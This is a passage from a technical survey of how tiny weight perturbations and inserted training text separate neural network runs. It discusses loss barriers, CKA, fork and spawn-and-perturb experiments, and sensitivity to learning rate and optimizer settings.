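Here ⟨K, L⟩ means multiplying corresponding entries and adding up the products. The result lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means the two tables match up to a constant factor. Reordering the neurons leaves K unchanged because each entry is a sum over all of them. CKA also ignores rotations and uniform scaling of the activations, but not every invertible linear change, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) points out. According to *Similarity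 and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could identify corresponding layers in networks trained from different starts, but the other measures they tried could not.

*Angular CKA* is the angle whose cosine is CKA, or arccos(CKA). It runs from 0 for matching representations to π/2, about 1.57, for unrelated ones, so it increases with dissimilarity like the other measures here. It also spreads out CKA values near 1, so that 0.99 corresponds to an angle of 0.14 and 0.95 to 0.32. (The formula printed in Kwok and colleagues' appendix omits the square root, and without it two identical models would not generally have an angle of zero.) Kwok and colleagues used 1,000 inputs, following *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022), where repeated random samples of that size gave reliable estimates.

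High CKA is weak evidence that two models share a basin. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, CKA across the layers ranged from 0.937 to 0.997 between models and their twins, and from 0.88 to 0.99 between models from different seeds. These ranges overlap even though the barriers differed by a factor of 33. CKA can also miss small changes, because the neurons whose activations vary most contribute most to K, and most inputs in a general sample have nothing to do with the inserted text. A model could store a new fact in a few weakly active neurons with almost no change in CKA.

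### Disagreement on individual examples

The most direct way to compare behaviour is to count the test examples on which two models give different answers. This count depends on how accurate the models are, because two models that are nearly always right have few chances to disagree. Frankle and colleagues measured this in networks from which they had removed most of the weights. With an error rate of 11% on 10,000 images, each network got 1,100 wrong, so two of them could disagree on at most 2,200. They disagreed on about 1,100, half the maximum. In a later version with 8.5% error, the maximum was 1,700 and they disagreed on about 350, or 21% of it. Better accuracy explains only part of this drop in disagreement.

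For language models, a finer measure compares the loss on each example:

D = √( Σᵢ (ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓᵢ(θ′))² )

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Squaring the differences stops gains on some examples from cancelling losses on others, as they can in a comparison of average losses. The refusal rates that Chang and colleagues compared prompt by prompt are another measure of this kind.

Two models can have a zero barrier between them and still make different predictions, because the barrier depends only on average loss. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.2 on one example and 1.0 on another, model B has the reverse, and the mixture halfway between them has 0.6 on both. The average loss is 0.6 at all three points, so if the loss on each example changes linearly along the line, the barrier is zero. In a two-way choice, a loss of 1.0 means a probability of 0.37 for the correct answer, so A and B each get a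 different example wrong and disagree on both.

Frankle and colleagues similarly found that copies of full-sized networks that separated later in training had much lower barriers, eventually close to zero, but disagreed on about as many images as copies that separated at the start. Disagreement fell gradually for the latest separations in only two variants of one network. In the networks with most weights removed, however, barriers and disagreement fell together. Kwok and colleagues also found that networks with no barrier between them still had nonzero angular CKA. Two networks with a low barrier between them may therefore behave differently, so their behaviour needs to be tested directly.

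### Loss on the inserted text

None of these measures focuses on the content of the inserted documents. Even if the test text included a 194-token passage, an improvement of 0.04 nats per token on that passage would lower the average loss over half a million tokens by only about 0.000015 nats. Detecting whether a model has learned the passage requires measuring the loss on the passage itself.

The twin is a poor reference for this because of the drift that Speck and Shepard's injected runs shared, which at the end of training reached 0.0522 nats on a passage the models had never seen. Their comparison between two models with different passages, P and Q, can be written as:

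gain(P) = L_P(θ_Q) − L_P(θ_P)

L_P is the average loss on passage P, θ_P is the model that trained on it, and θ_Q is the model that trained on Q instead. A positive value means that training on P helped with P more than training on Q did. The difference cancels any drift that both insertions caused equally. The passage was scored inside the same 1,024-token row it occupied in training, so the preceding text was also the same.

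Many tokens in a passage are easy to predict without having read it, and including them lowers the average difference. When Speck and Shepard counted only the 105 to 113 tokens that carried the content, every average difference rose by about a third. The measure still covers only one wording. A model may predict a passage better without being able to answer a question about it. It may also have learned the fact from other text, in which case both losses are low and the gain is small.

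### Dividing by the seed floor

A distance of 235 or a barrier of 0.15 means little without a reference. The *seed floor* of a measure is its value for two runs that differ only in seed, and dividing by it gives a ratio:

relative separation = m(model, twin) / m(twin from seed a, twin from seed b)

A value near 1 means that the insertion separated the two models on that measure about as much as a change of seed would. Estimating the floor requires several seeds. Speck and Shepard had eight twins, which form 28 pairs. Because each twin appears in seven pairs, the pairs are not independent, and the estimate is much less certain than one from 28 independent pairs would be.

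Ratios for different measures are hard to compare because their denominators can be distorted in different ways. On average, the Euclidean distance between Speck and Shepard's twin models was 44.1% of the distance between two seeds, but the loss barrier between twins was only 3.0% of the barrier between seeds. Reordered neurons inflate the Euclidean distance between seeds, so 44.1% is probably too low. The barrier between seeds is close to a practical ceiling, and Euclidean distance has no comparable limit. Midway between two seeds, the loss peaked near 8.1 nats, from endpoints of about 3.2. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. The barrier between seeds therefore covered nearly two thirds of the range between the trained models and uniform guessing, and a more dissimilar pair could not have raised it much further.

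A floor close to zero causes the opposite problem, because even a small effect can be a large multiple of it. The spillover that Banaei and colleagues found is 421 times the average difference between two seeds, but that average is small partly because differences on individual documents cancel. Two seeds can differ by far more on a single document, so a question about one document needs a seed floor measured on single documents.

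## How small differences grow early in training

Each gradient step changes the difference between two runs' weights. While this difference is tiny, a simple formula relates its growth to the learning rate and the curvature of the loss. Once the difference is larger, the formula fails, and only experiments can show how far the runs separate.

### Growth in a single step

Suppose two runs take a step of plain gradient descent on the same batch, one from weights θ and the other from θ + Δ. After the step, the difference between them is

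Δ(t+1) = Δ(t) − η · [g(θ + Δ) − g(θ)]

If Δ is small, the two gradients differ by about H · Δ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each step therefore multiplies Δ by about (I − η · H), as in the formula from the first section.

Along an eigenvector of H, multiplying by H scales a difference by a number λ, the curvature of the loss in that direction. The training step therefore multiplies that part of the difference by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a curvature λ of 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step switches the difference's sign and increases its size by half. After 40 steps, a difference of 0.00000001 has grown by a factor of about 11 million, to 0.11.

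| Curvature λ | Factor per step at η = 0.1 | Change in size over 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.5 | 11 million times larger |
| −0.5 | 1.05 | 7 times larger |
| 1 | 0.9 | 68 times smaller |
| 19 | −0.9 | 68 times smaller |
| 25 | −1.5 | 11 million times larger |

A difference grows if the curvature is negative or greater than 2/η, which is 20 here. Where the curvature is negative, the loss surface bends downwards like a ridge, and two runs on either side move apart. Where it is above 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom of a valley and lands higher on the opposite side.

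Over many steps, the formula becomes a product of such matrices, one per step. Kwok and colleagues derive an upper limit on the distance between two runs from the largest factor at any step. Actual growth can be much slower, because each batch has its own H, and a direction that one step stretches may shrink at the next. The *Lyapunov exponent* is the average logarithm of the growth per step. It is about 0.41 for a steady factor of 1.5, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting point lead to very different outcomes.

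Optimizers such as AdamW make the calculation longer, because their running averages also differ between the two runs. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, derive the corresponding formulas. A weight difference Δ first changes the gradient by h = H · Δ. This change then enters the average of past gradients, m, and the average of their squares, v:

Δm(t+1) = β₁ · Δm(t) + (1 − β₁) · h

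Δv(t+1) = β₂ · Δv(t) + 2(1 − β₂) · g · h

where the product g · h is taken weight by weight. AdamW divides m by the square root of v to get the next update, so a small change can have a large effect on weights where v is close to zero.

These averages also prolong the direct effect of an inserted document. Its gradient enters both averages at the step where the document appears, then fades. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the settings of Liu and colleagues' smaller model, the gradient's share of m halves about every 7 steps and its share of v about every 700.

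### Where the approximation ends

The formula ignores terms that grow with the square of the difference, so doubling a difference roughly quadruples the error. A toy problem with a single weight w shows what can happen next. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, use the loss

V(w) = w⁴/4 − w²/2

which has minima at −1 and 1, each with a curvature of 2. With a learning rate of 1.1, the factor near a minimum is 1 − 2.2 = −1.2. If one run starts at 0.9999 and another at 1.0001, the difference of 0.0002 grows by 20% per step and reaches about 0.05 after 30 steps. Then growth slows, and the difference levels off at 0.30, with each run alternating between about 0.81 and 1.12. Starting the runs ten times closer together only delays this by about 13 steps.

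In a large network, the distance can keep increasing after this point, but not exponentially. Each step can increase it by at most the combined length of the two runs' updates, so if the updates stay roughly the same length, the distance grows at most linearly.

Lyapunov exponents are therefore most useful close to a minimum. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a theorem that a minimum is locally stable under stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the standard method of training on small random batches) if the exponent is negative, and not locally stable if it is positive. The paper also describes using the exponent beyond local stability as highly nontrivial.

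### Changing a single bit

Before the experiments of Kwok and colleagues, Summers and Dinneen (2021) showed in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* that a tiny change to one weight can make two runs diverge. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They then trained it again with one weight in the first layer changed by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. Everything else was the same.

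After one pass through the training data, the accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points. After two passes the gap was 2.33 points, and after three it was 10.42. Both networks ended at about 90% accuracy, but they classified different images correctly. To measure this, Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks with different one-bit changes. On average, two of these networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7% for networks with different initial weights, data order, augmentation and hardware noise. By this measure, pairing would remove almost none of the variation.

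A small recurrent language model gave a similar result. Models with a one-bit change disagreed on 17.7% of predictions, and models with every source of randomness varied disagreed on 17.4%. The pattern was weaker for handwritten digits, an easy task on which networks reach 99% accuracy. A one-bit change there produced about half as much disagreement as varying every source of randomness (0.30% compared with 0.56%).

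Summers and Dinneen also tested whether the effect needs a deep network. In linear models, which have no hidden layers, a one-bit change altered no test predictions, and the perturbed run stayed very close to the original throughout training. The loss of a linear model has no negative curvature, which rules out one of the two ways differences can grow. Adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back.

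### The spawn-and-perturb experiment

Kwok and colleagues studied how the effect depends on the size and timing of the change. Their method adapts Frankle and colleagues' experiments with copied networks. Copies that train on different data orders receive new differences at every step, which makes it hard to tell how much of the final gap comes from amplification. In a spawn-and-perturb experiment, there is only one difference:

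1. Train a network to step t.
2. Make two copies and add a small perturbation to the weights of one.
3. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, the same image augmentation and deterministic arithmetic.
4. Compare the finished networks.

Without a perturbation, the two copies finished with exactly the same weights, which confirms that the procedure adds no differences of its own.

Kwok and colleagues used two kinds of perturbation. A *batch perturbation* points along the gradient of a newly drawn batch, like an extra training step. A *Gaussian perturbation* has a random direction, and its size in each layer is proportional to the scale of that layer's initial weights. They set the overall size of both kinds relative to the initial weights, so a perturbation of 0.01 is about 1% as large as those weights. A batch perturbation is more like an inserted document, which also changes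 the weights through a gradient.

In their main experiments, Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with SGD for 25,000 steps. The learning rate rose to 0.1 over the first 2% of training and then fell steadily. They repeated each experiment with three seeds and measured the loss barrier between the finished networks.

At initialization, a batch perturbation of 0.01% was enough to produce a large barrier. Shrinking the perturbation further leads to numerical problems, so Kwok and colleagues kept this relative size and applied it to smaller and smaller fractions of the weights. Even perturbing about one weight in a million produced a barrier, although this change is well below the noise from nondeterministic hardware.

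The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when applied only 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125. According to the study's poster, most of the drop in sensitivity happens within the first 2% of training. Halfway through training, only a perturbation about 10% as large as the initial weights still produced a barrier.

A change at initialization passes through the same later steps as a change at step 125, plus the first 125 steps. Since training is less sensitive to the change at step 125, those first steps must enlarge the earlier change or turn it towards directions that later training amplifies. A falling learning rate cannot explain the drop in sensitivity, because the learning rate was still rising at step 125 and had reached only a quarter of its peak.

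*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also reports an early phase in which small perturbations can lead to loss barriers, and a later phase in which training is more stable. The study tracked the *empirical neural tangent kernel*, which describes how a small weight update from one example would change the network's outputs on others. The kernel changed a lot early in training and then settled down. If updates have more predictable effects in the later phase, a small disturbance is less likely to redirect learning.

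Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for a while before letting the random choices vary. Starting the variation after 50 of 500 passes through the data produced nearly as much spread in final accuracy as starting it at once, and later starts reduced the spread only gradually. This is compatible with a short early period that decides the network's basin, because they introduced new noise at every step once the variation began, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change. Summers and Dinneen also measured accuracy, and networks with almost no barrier between them can still classify different images correctly.

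### What the perturbation changes

Kwok and colleagues found that random Gaussian perturbations at initialization also led to high barriers, so early sensitivity is not limited to a few special directions that batch gradients follow. Later in training, networks tolerated Gaussian perturbations better than batch perturbations of the same size, so tests with random noise may underestimate the effect of inserting text late.

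The linear picture may explain why the direction of a perturbation matters so little at the start. In a network with a million weights, a random perturbation typically has about a thousandth of its length along any one direction. If that component grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, it becomes about a thousand times larger in only 17 steps. So if amplification is strong for even a short time, nearly any perturbation contains enough of the fastest-growing directions to grow large.

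The type of weight perturbed also made little difference. The main experiments did not perturb biases or normalization weights, but perturbing only those parameters gave similar results.

Another possibility is that the perturbed network learns the same function with its neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues conjectured in an early workshop version of the study that a network's sensitivity is related to how easily its neurons can be reordered relative to another network's. The full study gives this idea little support. Pairs with higher barriers tended to have more reordered neurons, but the relationship was weak, and weight matching did not lower the barriers.

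The internal representations also suggest that the networks learned different things. Earlier and larger perturbations made the two networks' activations on the same images less similar, as measured by angular CKA, and pairs with less similar activations also had higher barriers. When Kwok and colleagues combined each pair into an ensemble by averaging the two networks' outputs, ensembles of less similar networks were more accurate on test images. Reordering neurons cannot produce this gain, because it leaves a network's outputs unchanged, and averaging identical outputs has no effect. At least part of the separation must therefore affect what the networks predict.

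*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) connects the barriers to the top *singular vectors* of the weight matrices, which are the directions in which each matrix amplifies its input most. Runs that remain linearly connected share many of these directions. When the experimenters applied random perturbations before the top directions had settled, the finished networks no longer shared them, and larger perturbations led to higher barriers. The paper suggests that averaging two networks removes the important directions they do not share, which would explain why the averaged network performs poorly. Since the same perturbations changed both the shared directions and the barriers, the experiment cannot establish whether one change caused the other.

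### Growth over the whole of training

If the linear formula held throughout training with a steady growth factor, the distance between two runs would grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues measured both distance and barrier during training, and neither grew exponentially. The curves for perturbations of different sizes were also nearly indistinguishable, whereas under the linear formula a perturbation that started a hundred times larger than another would stay a hundred times larger.

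The results suggest that training does not keep multiplying a difference at a constant rate, but they are compatible with a short burst of exponential growth. The two runs in the one-weight example also ended up equally far apart whatever the size of their initial difference. In a network, the runs could drift apart more slowly for thousands of steps after a similar burst. Kwok and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

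Sustained exponential growth does occur under less usual conditions. Jiménez-González and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons on handwritten digits, using the whole training set at every step to avoid batch noise. To create a small difference between runs, they changed each weight by at most 0.00000001. At a learning rate of 10, the distance between runs grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off. The average exponent over 50 initializations was about 0.68, so the distance nearly doubled at each step.

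In these experiments, small differences did not grow exponentially from any initialization at the small learning rates normal for such a network. The transition to exponential growth came at learning rates between 1 and 10. Training reached 90% test accuracy fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, close to the point where nearly every initialization led to exponential growth. A learning rate that makes training fast can therefore also make it very sensitive to small changes.

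### Settings that change the sensitivity

Kwok and colleagues repeated the experiment with several changes to the standard training recipe. In some cases, they adjusted the number of steps so that the networks reached a similar loss.

| Setting | Change from the standard recipe | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | 5,000 steps instead of 500 | More stable |
| Width and depth | Wider network with 8 layers instead of 20 | More stable, with the largest gain of any single change |
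| Batch size | 512 images instead of 128, with 10,000 steps | More stable in the main text, less stable in the appendix |
| Optimizer | AdamW instead of SGD, with 20,000 steps | Less stable |
| Weight decay | Added to SGD, with 20,000 steps | Less stable in the main text, slightly more stable in the appendix |

The study is inconsistent about the effects of batch size and weight decay. The conference poster agrees with the main text, but the appendix describes higher barriers with larger batches and slightly better stability with weight decay, particularly just after initialization, so the direction of both effects is uncertain. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of width and depth, because the more stable network was both wider and shallower.

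The effect of warmup fits the linear picture. Under plain gradient descent with a peak learning rate of 0.1, a direction with curvature 25 starts to amplify differences when the learning rate passes 0.08. That happens at step 400 with a 500-step warmup and at step 4,000 with a 5,000-step warmup, and by the later step the network may have left the sensitive region. A lower learning rate also slows growth in directions of negative curvature but cannot stop the growth. At a curvature of −5, the per-step growth factor falls from 1.5 to 1.05 when the learning rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

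Kwok and colleagues offer only tentative explanations for the other settings. AdamW and weight decay may lead training through regions where the loss surface curves more sharply. Wide, shallow networks may behave more like models whose output is linear in their weights, and Summers and Dinneen found linear models almost perfectly stable.

None of these settings removed the instability at initialization. Kwok and colleagues' most stable combination, the wide network with the long warmup, was more stable than either change alone, but perturbing it at the start still produced barriers. Most language models use AdamW, weight decay and many layers, so an experimenter should not expect an ordinary recipe to keep paired runs from diverging after an early insertion. Changing the recipe to make the pair more stable would also change the model under study.

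### Tests on language-model pretraining

Kwok and colleagues tested language models only in fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment during pretraining, on a model with 77 million weights trained for 5,000 steps on C4, a collection of web text. At ten checkpoints, they changed either the weights or one of the optimizer's two averages, usually by one part in 100,000. They then trained the original and the perturbed copy on the same batches for at least 200 more steps.

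The effect depended strongly on the checkpoint. After a change to the weights at step 2,000 and another 200 steps of training, the two copies ranked different tokens first at 35.7% of positions. When both continued the same 128 prompts by always choosing the most likely next token, only one pair of continuations matched exactly. The copies also gave different answers to 16.2% of multiple-choice benchmark questions, yet their losses on held-out text stayed close. In a longer comparison, the copies from step 2,000 disagreed on about 27% of tokens after 1,000 steps, while copies from step 4,000 disagreed on only 1% to 1.5%.

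Liu and colleagues somewhat overstate the separation between the copies from step 2,000 when they describe them as taking nearly independent steps. After 200 steps, the copies' updates differed by 0.96 times the length of the original update. Unrelated updates of equal length would differ by √2, or about 1.41, times their length, which is about the value measured when the copies trained on different batches. A ratio of 0.96 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.54, so the updates still had much in common.

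Changing the optimizer's averages had about as much effect as changing the weights. Averaged over the ten checkpoints, the updates differed by 0.505 of their length after a change to the weights, 0.507 after a change to the average gradient, and 0.529 after a change to the average squared gradient. Matching only the weights at the start of paired runs would therefore leave a difference in the optimizer's averages that matters about as much as a difference in the weights.

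The size of a weight perturbation again made little difference over a hundredfold range. Rounding may account for some of this. The model did much of its arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Rounding erases a change of one part in a million in most weights, but the few weights that cross a rounding boundary can change by nearly 1%. The disturbance is then larger than the experimenter intended.

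Liu and colleagues attribute the differences between checkpoints to short windows of high sensitivity, which they identify with a score based on the formulas for AdamW. The learning rate explains much of the pattern more simply. It fell from about 0.00069 at step 2,000 to 0.00019 at step 4,000. Across the ten checkpoints, it correlated at 0.984 with the separation of the updates after 200 steps, compared with 0.640 for the score. When they compared checkpoints from different seeds at the same step, with nearly equal learning rates and validation losses, those with higher scores showed almost no extra separation.

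Reducing and damping the updates in selected periods cut disagreement on the most likely token from 35.7% to 0.83%, but it also raised validation loss by 0.11 nats. Choosing the periods by gradient size instead of by the score lowered disagreement to 0.76%. The added loss is a serious drawback for a paired experiment because it is larger than many of the effects an experimenter would want to measure.

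The sensitive checkpoints in these runs came from the middle of training, between steps 1,500 and 3,500 in three seeds, whereas Kwok and colleagues found the greatest sensitivity at initialization. The two results concern different outcomes. Liu and colleagues did not perturb a network at initialization or measure loss barriers, and models can disagree over tokens while remaining linearly connected. A high learning rate in mid-training may therefore make two models' predictions diverge without moving the models into different basins.

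Liu and colleagues also continued pretraining OLMo 2 1B for 2,000 steps, with a peak learning rate of 0.00002, one-fortieth of the small model's. Averaged over all perturbations, the copies' predictions differed on 2.3% of tokens after both 200 and 1,000 steps, and their losses differed by less than 0.001 nats. But more than a third of their generated continuations differed, because a single different token changes the context for every later token.

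## When later differences stay in one connected region

A tiny change at initialization can put two runs in different basins, but the same change later in training often leaves them in the same one. Most of the evidence comes from fork experiments, in which researchers copy a partly trained network and train the copies separately. These experiments show roughly when a given network settles into a basin, although the timing depends on how the copies' training differs.

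### The fork experiment

Frankle and colleagues introduced the experiment to find out how far randomness in training affects where a network ends up:

1. Train an image classifier to step k and copy it.
2. Train each copy to the end with its own SGD noise, which means a different random order of the images and different random alterations to them.
3. Measure the barrier between the finished copies, as a rise in error rate instead of loss.

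They used three initializations for each network and three runs per initialization. They called a network stable from step k if the average barrier was below 2 percentage points.

When the copies separated at initialization, only LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, passed this test. Its error rose by less than 1 point along the line. For the four larger networks, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. As k increased, the rise became smaller, and it disappeared while the networks still had much to learn:

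| Network and data | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% | About 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% | About 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% | About 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% | About 55% | 24% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. The table gives onsets measured on test images, but ResNet-50 became stable later on training images.

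At the onset of stability, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were still closer to their initial weights than to their final ones, so each network's basin was determined well before it reached its final weights. Copies of ResNet-20 that separated at step 2,000 moved apart in weight space but stayed connected, with no barrier between them at any later epoch.

A barrier between two intermediate checkpoints does not prove that the finished models will be in different basins. Frankle and colleagues also forked a version of VGG-16 from which they had removed most of the weights. When the copies separated at step 1,000, a barrier between them appeared quickly, then shrank to zero by the end of training.

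### Ruling out shorter training and a lower learning rate

Copies that separate later have fewer steps to move apart. Frankle and colleagues tested whether this explained their result by resetting the learning-rate schedule after the fork and training both copies for the full number of steps, regardless of the fork step k. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so they depended on the state of the network at the fork and not on how much training remained.

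This control covers only ResNet-20 and VGG-16. Both become stable after about 2% or 3% of training, so the shorter training after a fork at that point was unlikely to matter much. The ImageNet networks become stable after 16% to 20% of training, and they had no such control.

A falling learning rate is not the cause in the smaller networks either. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 trained at a constant rate of 0.1 until step 32,000, long after they had become stable. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) kept the learning rate of a ResNet-20 constant for the whole run in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. The barrier between copies again fell close to zero if they separated after the first few epochs.

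### A single change compared with continuing noise

Copies in a fork experiment keep receiving different batches, while those in Kwok and colleagues' spawn-and-perturb experiments differ by a single perturbation. The networks kept becoming more stable to such perturbations after the first few percent of training, and by the halfway point it took a perturbation of about 10% of the initialization scale to produce a barrier.

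The onset in a fork experiment is thus the point where a network's tolerance exceeds one particular disturbance, the noise of ordinary training. The tolerance keeps growing afterwards, but a fork experiment cannot detect this because the barrier is already close to zero.

We would expect copies that keep receiving different batches to separate at least as much as copies that differ only once. Kwok and colleagues write this as

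E[d(F(θ, ξ), F(θ + ε, ξ′))] ≥ E[d(F(θ, ξ), F(θ + ε, ξ))]

Here F carries out the rest of training, ε is the perturbation, d is a measure of the difference between the finished networks, and ξ and ξ′ are independent samples of training noise. They give no proof, and the inequality need not hold for every measure, but they checked it for loss barriers. They repeated the fork experiment and compared it with a perturbation scaled to the size of SGD noise at the same step, which is equivalent to letting the copies train on different batches for one step only. The perturbation produced barriers no higher than those from the forks.

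If copies of a network remain connected when all their later batches differ, then paired runs that differ at only one step will probably remain connected too. But copies that remain connected after one small change may still end up in different basins after thousands of them.

### Why there is no universal safe step

The one-weight loss from the previous section, V(w) = w⁴/4 − w²/2, shows why the onset depends on the disturbance. A ridge at 0 separates its minima at −1 and 1. An undisturbed run that starts at 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.1 moves slowly to 1. Subtracting 0.02 at the start moves the run across the ridge, so it ends at −1. The barrier between the two outcomes is 0.25.

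By step 40, the undisturbed run has reached about 0.42. Subtracting 0.02 at that point no longer changes where it ends, because only a reduction of more than 0.42 would push it across the ridge. The sensitive period has therefore ended for a change of 0.02 but not for a change of 0.5. The direction of the change also matters, since adding 0.02 at any step leaves the run on the same side.

After the earliest steps of training, a network tolerates changes to its weights better in some directions than in others. Kwok and colleagues therefore warn that results based on training noise may not carry over to other kinds of change. An inserted document pushes the weights along its own gradient. If the document resembles the rest of the data, that push should resemble ordinary batch noise, but a document in a rare language or an unusual format could push the weights in a direction that fork experiments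 seldom test.

The network and the training recipe also affect when a network becomes stable. When Frankle and colleagues removed most of the weights from their ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 became stable at epoch 5 instead of 18, and Inception-v3 at epoch 6 instead of 28. They chose the weights by training the full network and removing the smallest ones. When they removed the same number of weights at random, only LeNet ever became stable. The same network can also behave differently under another recipe. Frankle and colleagues trained ResNet-20 for 63,000 steps with no warmup, while Kwok and colleagues trained theirs for 25,000 steps with a warmup and a different kind of normalization, so a percentage from one study does not correspond to the same percentage in the other.

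Percentages from image classifiers are an even weaker guide to language models. Speck and Shepard inserted text into a small language model at step 200, or 2% of the way through training. That point is between the onsets of stability for VGG-16 and ResNet-20, but this doesn't show whether the language model was already stable.

### Is training nearly linear after the onset?

One proposed explanation for the stable phase is that the network starts to behave like a model whose outputs are linear in its weights. Near some weights θ₀, the outputs of any smooth network are approximately

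f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x) · (θ − θ₀)

where J(x) holds the rate at which each output changes with each weight. Suppose this were exact over the whole region that two copies explore. A network with the average of their weights would then give the average of their outputs on every input. The usual training loss is a convex function of the outputs, so the loss at an average of two outputs is never above the average of the two losses. No barrier could form, whatever batches the copies had seen.

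For instance, if one copy gives both answers in a two-way classification the same score and the other copy scores the correct answer 4 points higher than the wrong one, their losses are 0.69 and 0.02, which average 0.36. The linear mixture scores the correct answer 2 points higher, and its loss is only 0.13.

Fort and colleagues tested how close real training comes to this case by measuring how fast the neural tangent kernel changes. The kernel is J(x) · J(x′)ᵀ for each pair of inputs, and it stays constant if training is linear. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 classes, the kernel changed rapidly at first. Its rate of change then fell over the same few epochs as the barrier between copies did, and settled at a low but nonzero level.

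They also trained networks normally up to a chosen epoch, froze J, and finished training with the linear approximation. Freezing J after three or four epochs reduced the final error to at most a third of the error from freezing it at initialization. But the linear approximation matched ordinary training only when they waited until epoch 30 to 90 of 200 to switch to it.

These results are a problem for the simple version of the explanation. The barrier disappeared when the copies separated after two or three epochs, but the linear approximation remained worse than full training until at least epoch 30. So for most of the period between those points, copies that separated ended in one basin even though their training was not close to linear. Linearity is enough to prevent a barrier, but it evidently isn't necessary.

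A narrower version fits better, which is that after the onset the network may be nearly linear for small steps but not for the large steps that normal training takes. When Fort and colleagues compared the linear approximation with full training at a very low learning rate, the advantage of full training disappeared in the first few epochs, along with the barrier. Both versions rest on correlation. Many properties of a network change in the first few epochs, and the experiments did not change the kernel's behaviour separately to test whether that changed the barrier.

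### Other explanations for the stable phase

Curvature may also limit how much later differences grow. Frankle and colleagues point to earlier evidence that the curvature of the loss settles early in training into a few large values and many small ones. Small differences grow only in directions of negative or very high curvature. If few such directions remain after the first part of training, later differences would have less opportunity to grow. Frankle and colleagues mention this work as a parallel to their own finding and did not test whether curvature causes it.

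Linearly connected runs share singular vectors, which similarly suggests that once those directions have settled, a disturbance may change the details of the solution but not its main features.

Training is not always sensitive to small differences at initialization, which complicates any explanation based only on the random state of a new network. Kwok and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers in which a "student" network started very close to a randomly initialized "teacher". The student moved far during training but remained linearly connected to the teacher. Kwok and colleagues say further work is needed to explain why this case differs from theirs.

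### How alike connected models behave

In Frankle and colleagues' full-sized networks, forking later removed the barrier but generally not the disagreement on test images. Fort and colleagues obtained a different result. To allow for accuracy, they divided the share of images on which two copies disagreed by the share expected if the copies made unrelated errors:

Z = p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p) + pp′(K − 2)/(K − 1)

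Here p and p′ are the two error rates and K is the number of classes. Two networks with 10% error on ten classes would disagree on 18.9% of images if their errors were unrelated. If they actually disagree on 9.4%, the normalized distance is about 0.5.

By this measure, copies in the same basin were more alike than copies in different basins. Forking later brought the copies' predictions closer together even after the barrier had disappeared. This held at a constant learning rate and after enough training for the distances to stabilize. Accounting for accuracy does not obviously explain why the two studies disagree, because a full-sized network's final accuracy should depend little on when its copies separate. Differences in the training recipe may be responsible.

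Neither study found that copies in one basin become interchangeable. In a paired run, a late insertion probably makes the two copies less likely to end up in different basins, but it is less certain how much it reduces their disagreement on individual examples.

### Does changed data act like extra gradient noise?

The copies in a fork experiment train on the same data in different orders. In paired runs the data itself differs, so it matters whether a difference in content has the same effect as a difference in order.

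Before the fork experiments, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained copies of simple networks from the same initialization on subsets of the MNIST handwritten digits that had no images in common. According to Frankle and colleagues, the test error was constant along the straight line between the finished networks, and this was the only example of linear mode connectivity known at the time.

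Training on completely different images therefore need not lead to different basins. But MNIST is an easy task, and Frankle and colleagues' small MNIST network was also stable to SGD noise from initialization. The result may reflect how small networks behave on easy tasks more than how data differences affect training.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) split MNIST and CIFAR-10 each into random halves and trained two copies of a network from the same initialization, one on each half. To hold ordinary SGD noise fixed, they matched the batches so that both copies saw different images of the same classes at each step.

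With batches of 32 images, nearly all the deeper networks developed barriers. Networks with one hidden layer did not, and their mixtures lost at most 5 percentage points of accuracy. Larger batches and lower learning rates reduced the barriers. ResNets trained on the two halves of MNIST eventually became linearly connected. Deeper ResNets were less stable than shallower ones under the same settings.

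Hepburn and colleagues interpret a difference in data as an additional source of gradient noise. They use a formula from earlier researchers for the scale of SGD noise:

g = η · (N/B − 1)

where η is the learning rate, N the number of training examples and B the batch size. With 25,000 images, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 32, g is 0.78. Batches of 512 reduce it to 0.05. If differences in data act like this noise, larger batches and lower learning rates should reduce their effect as well, which is what happened.

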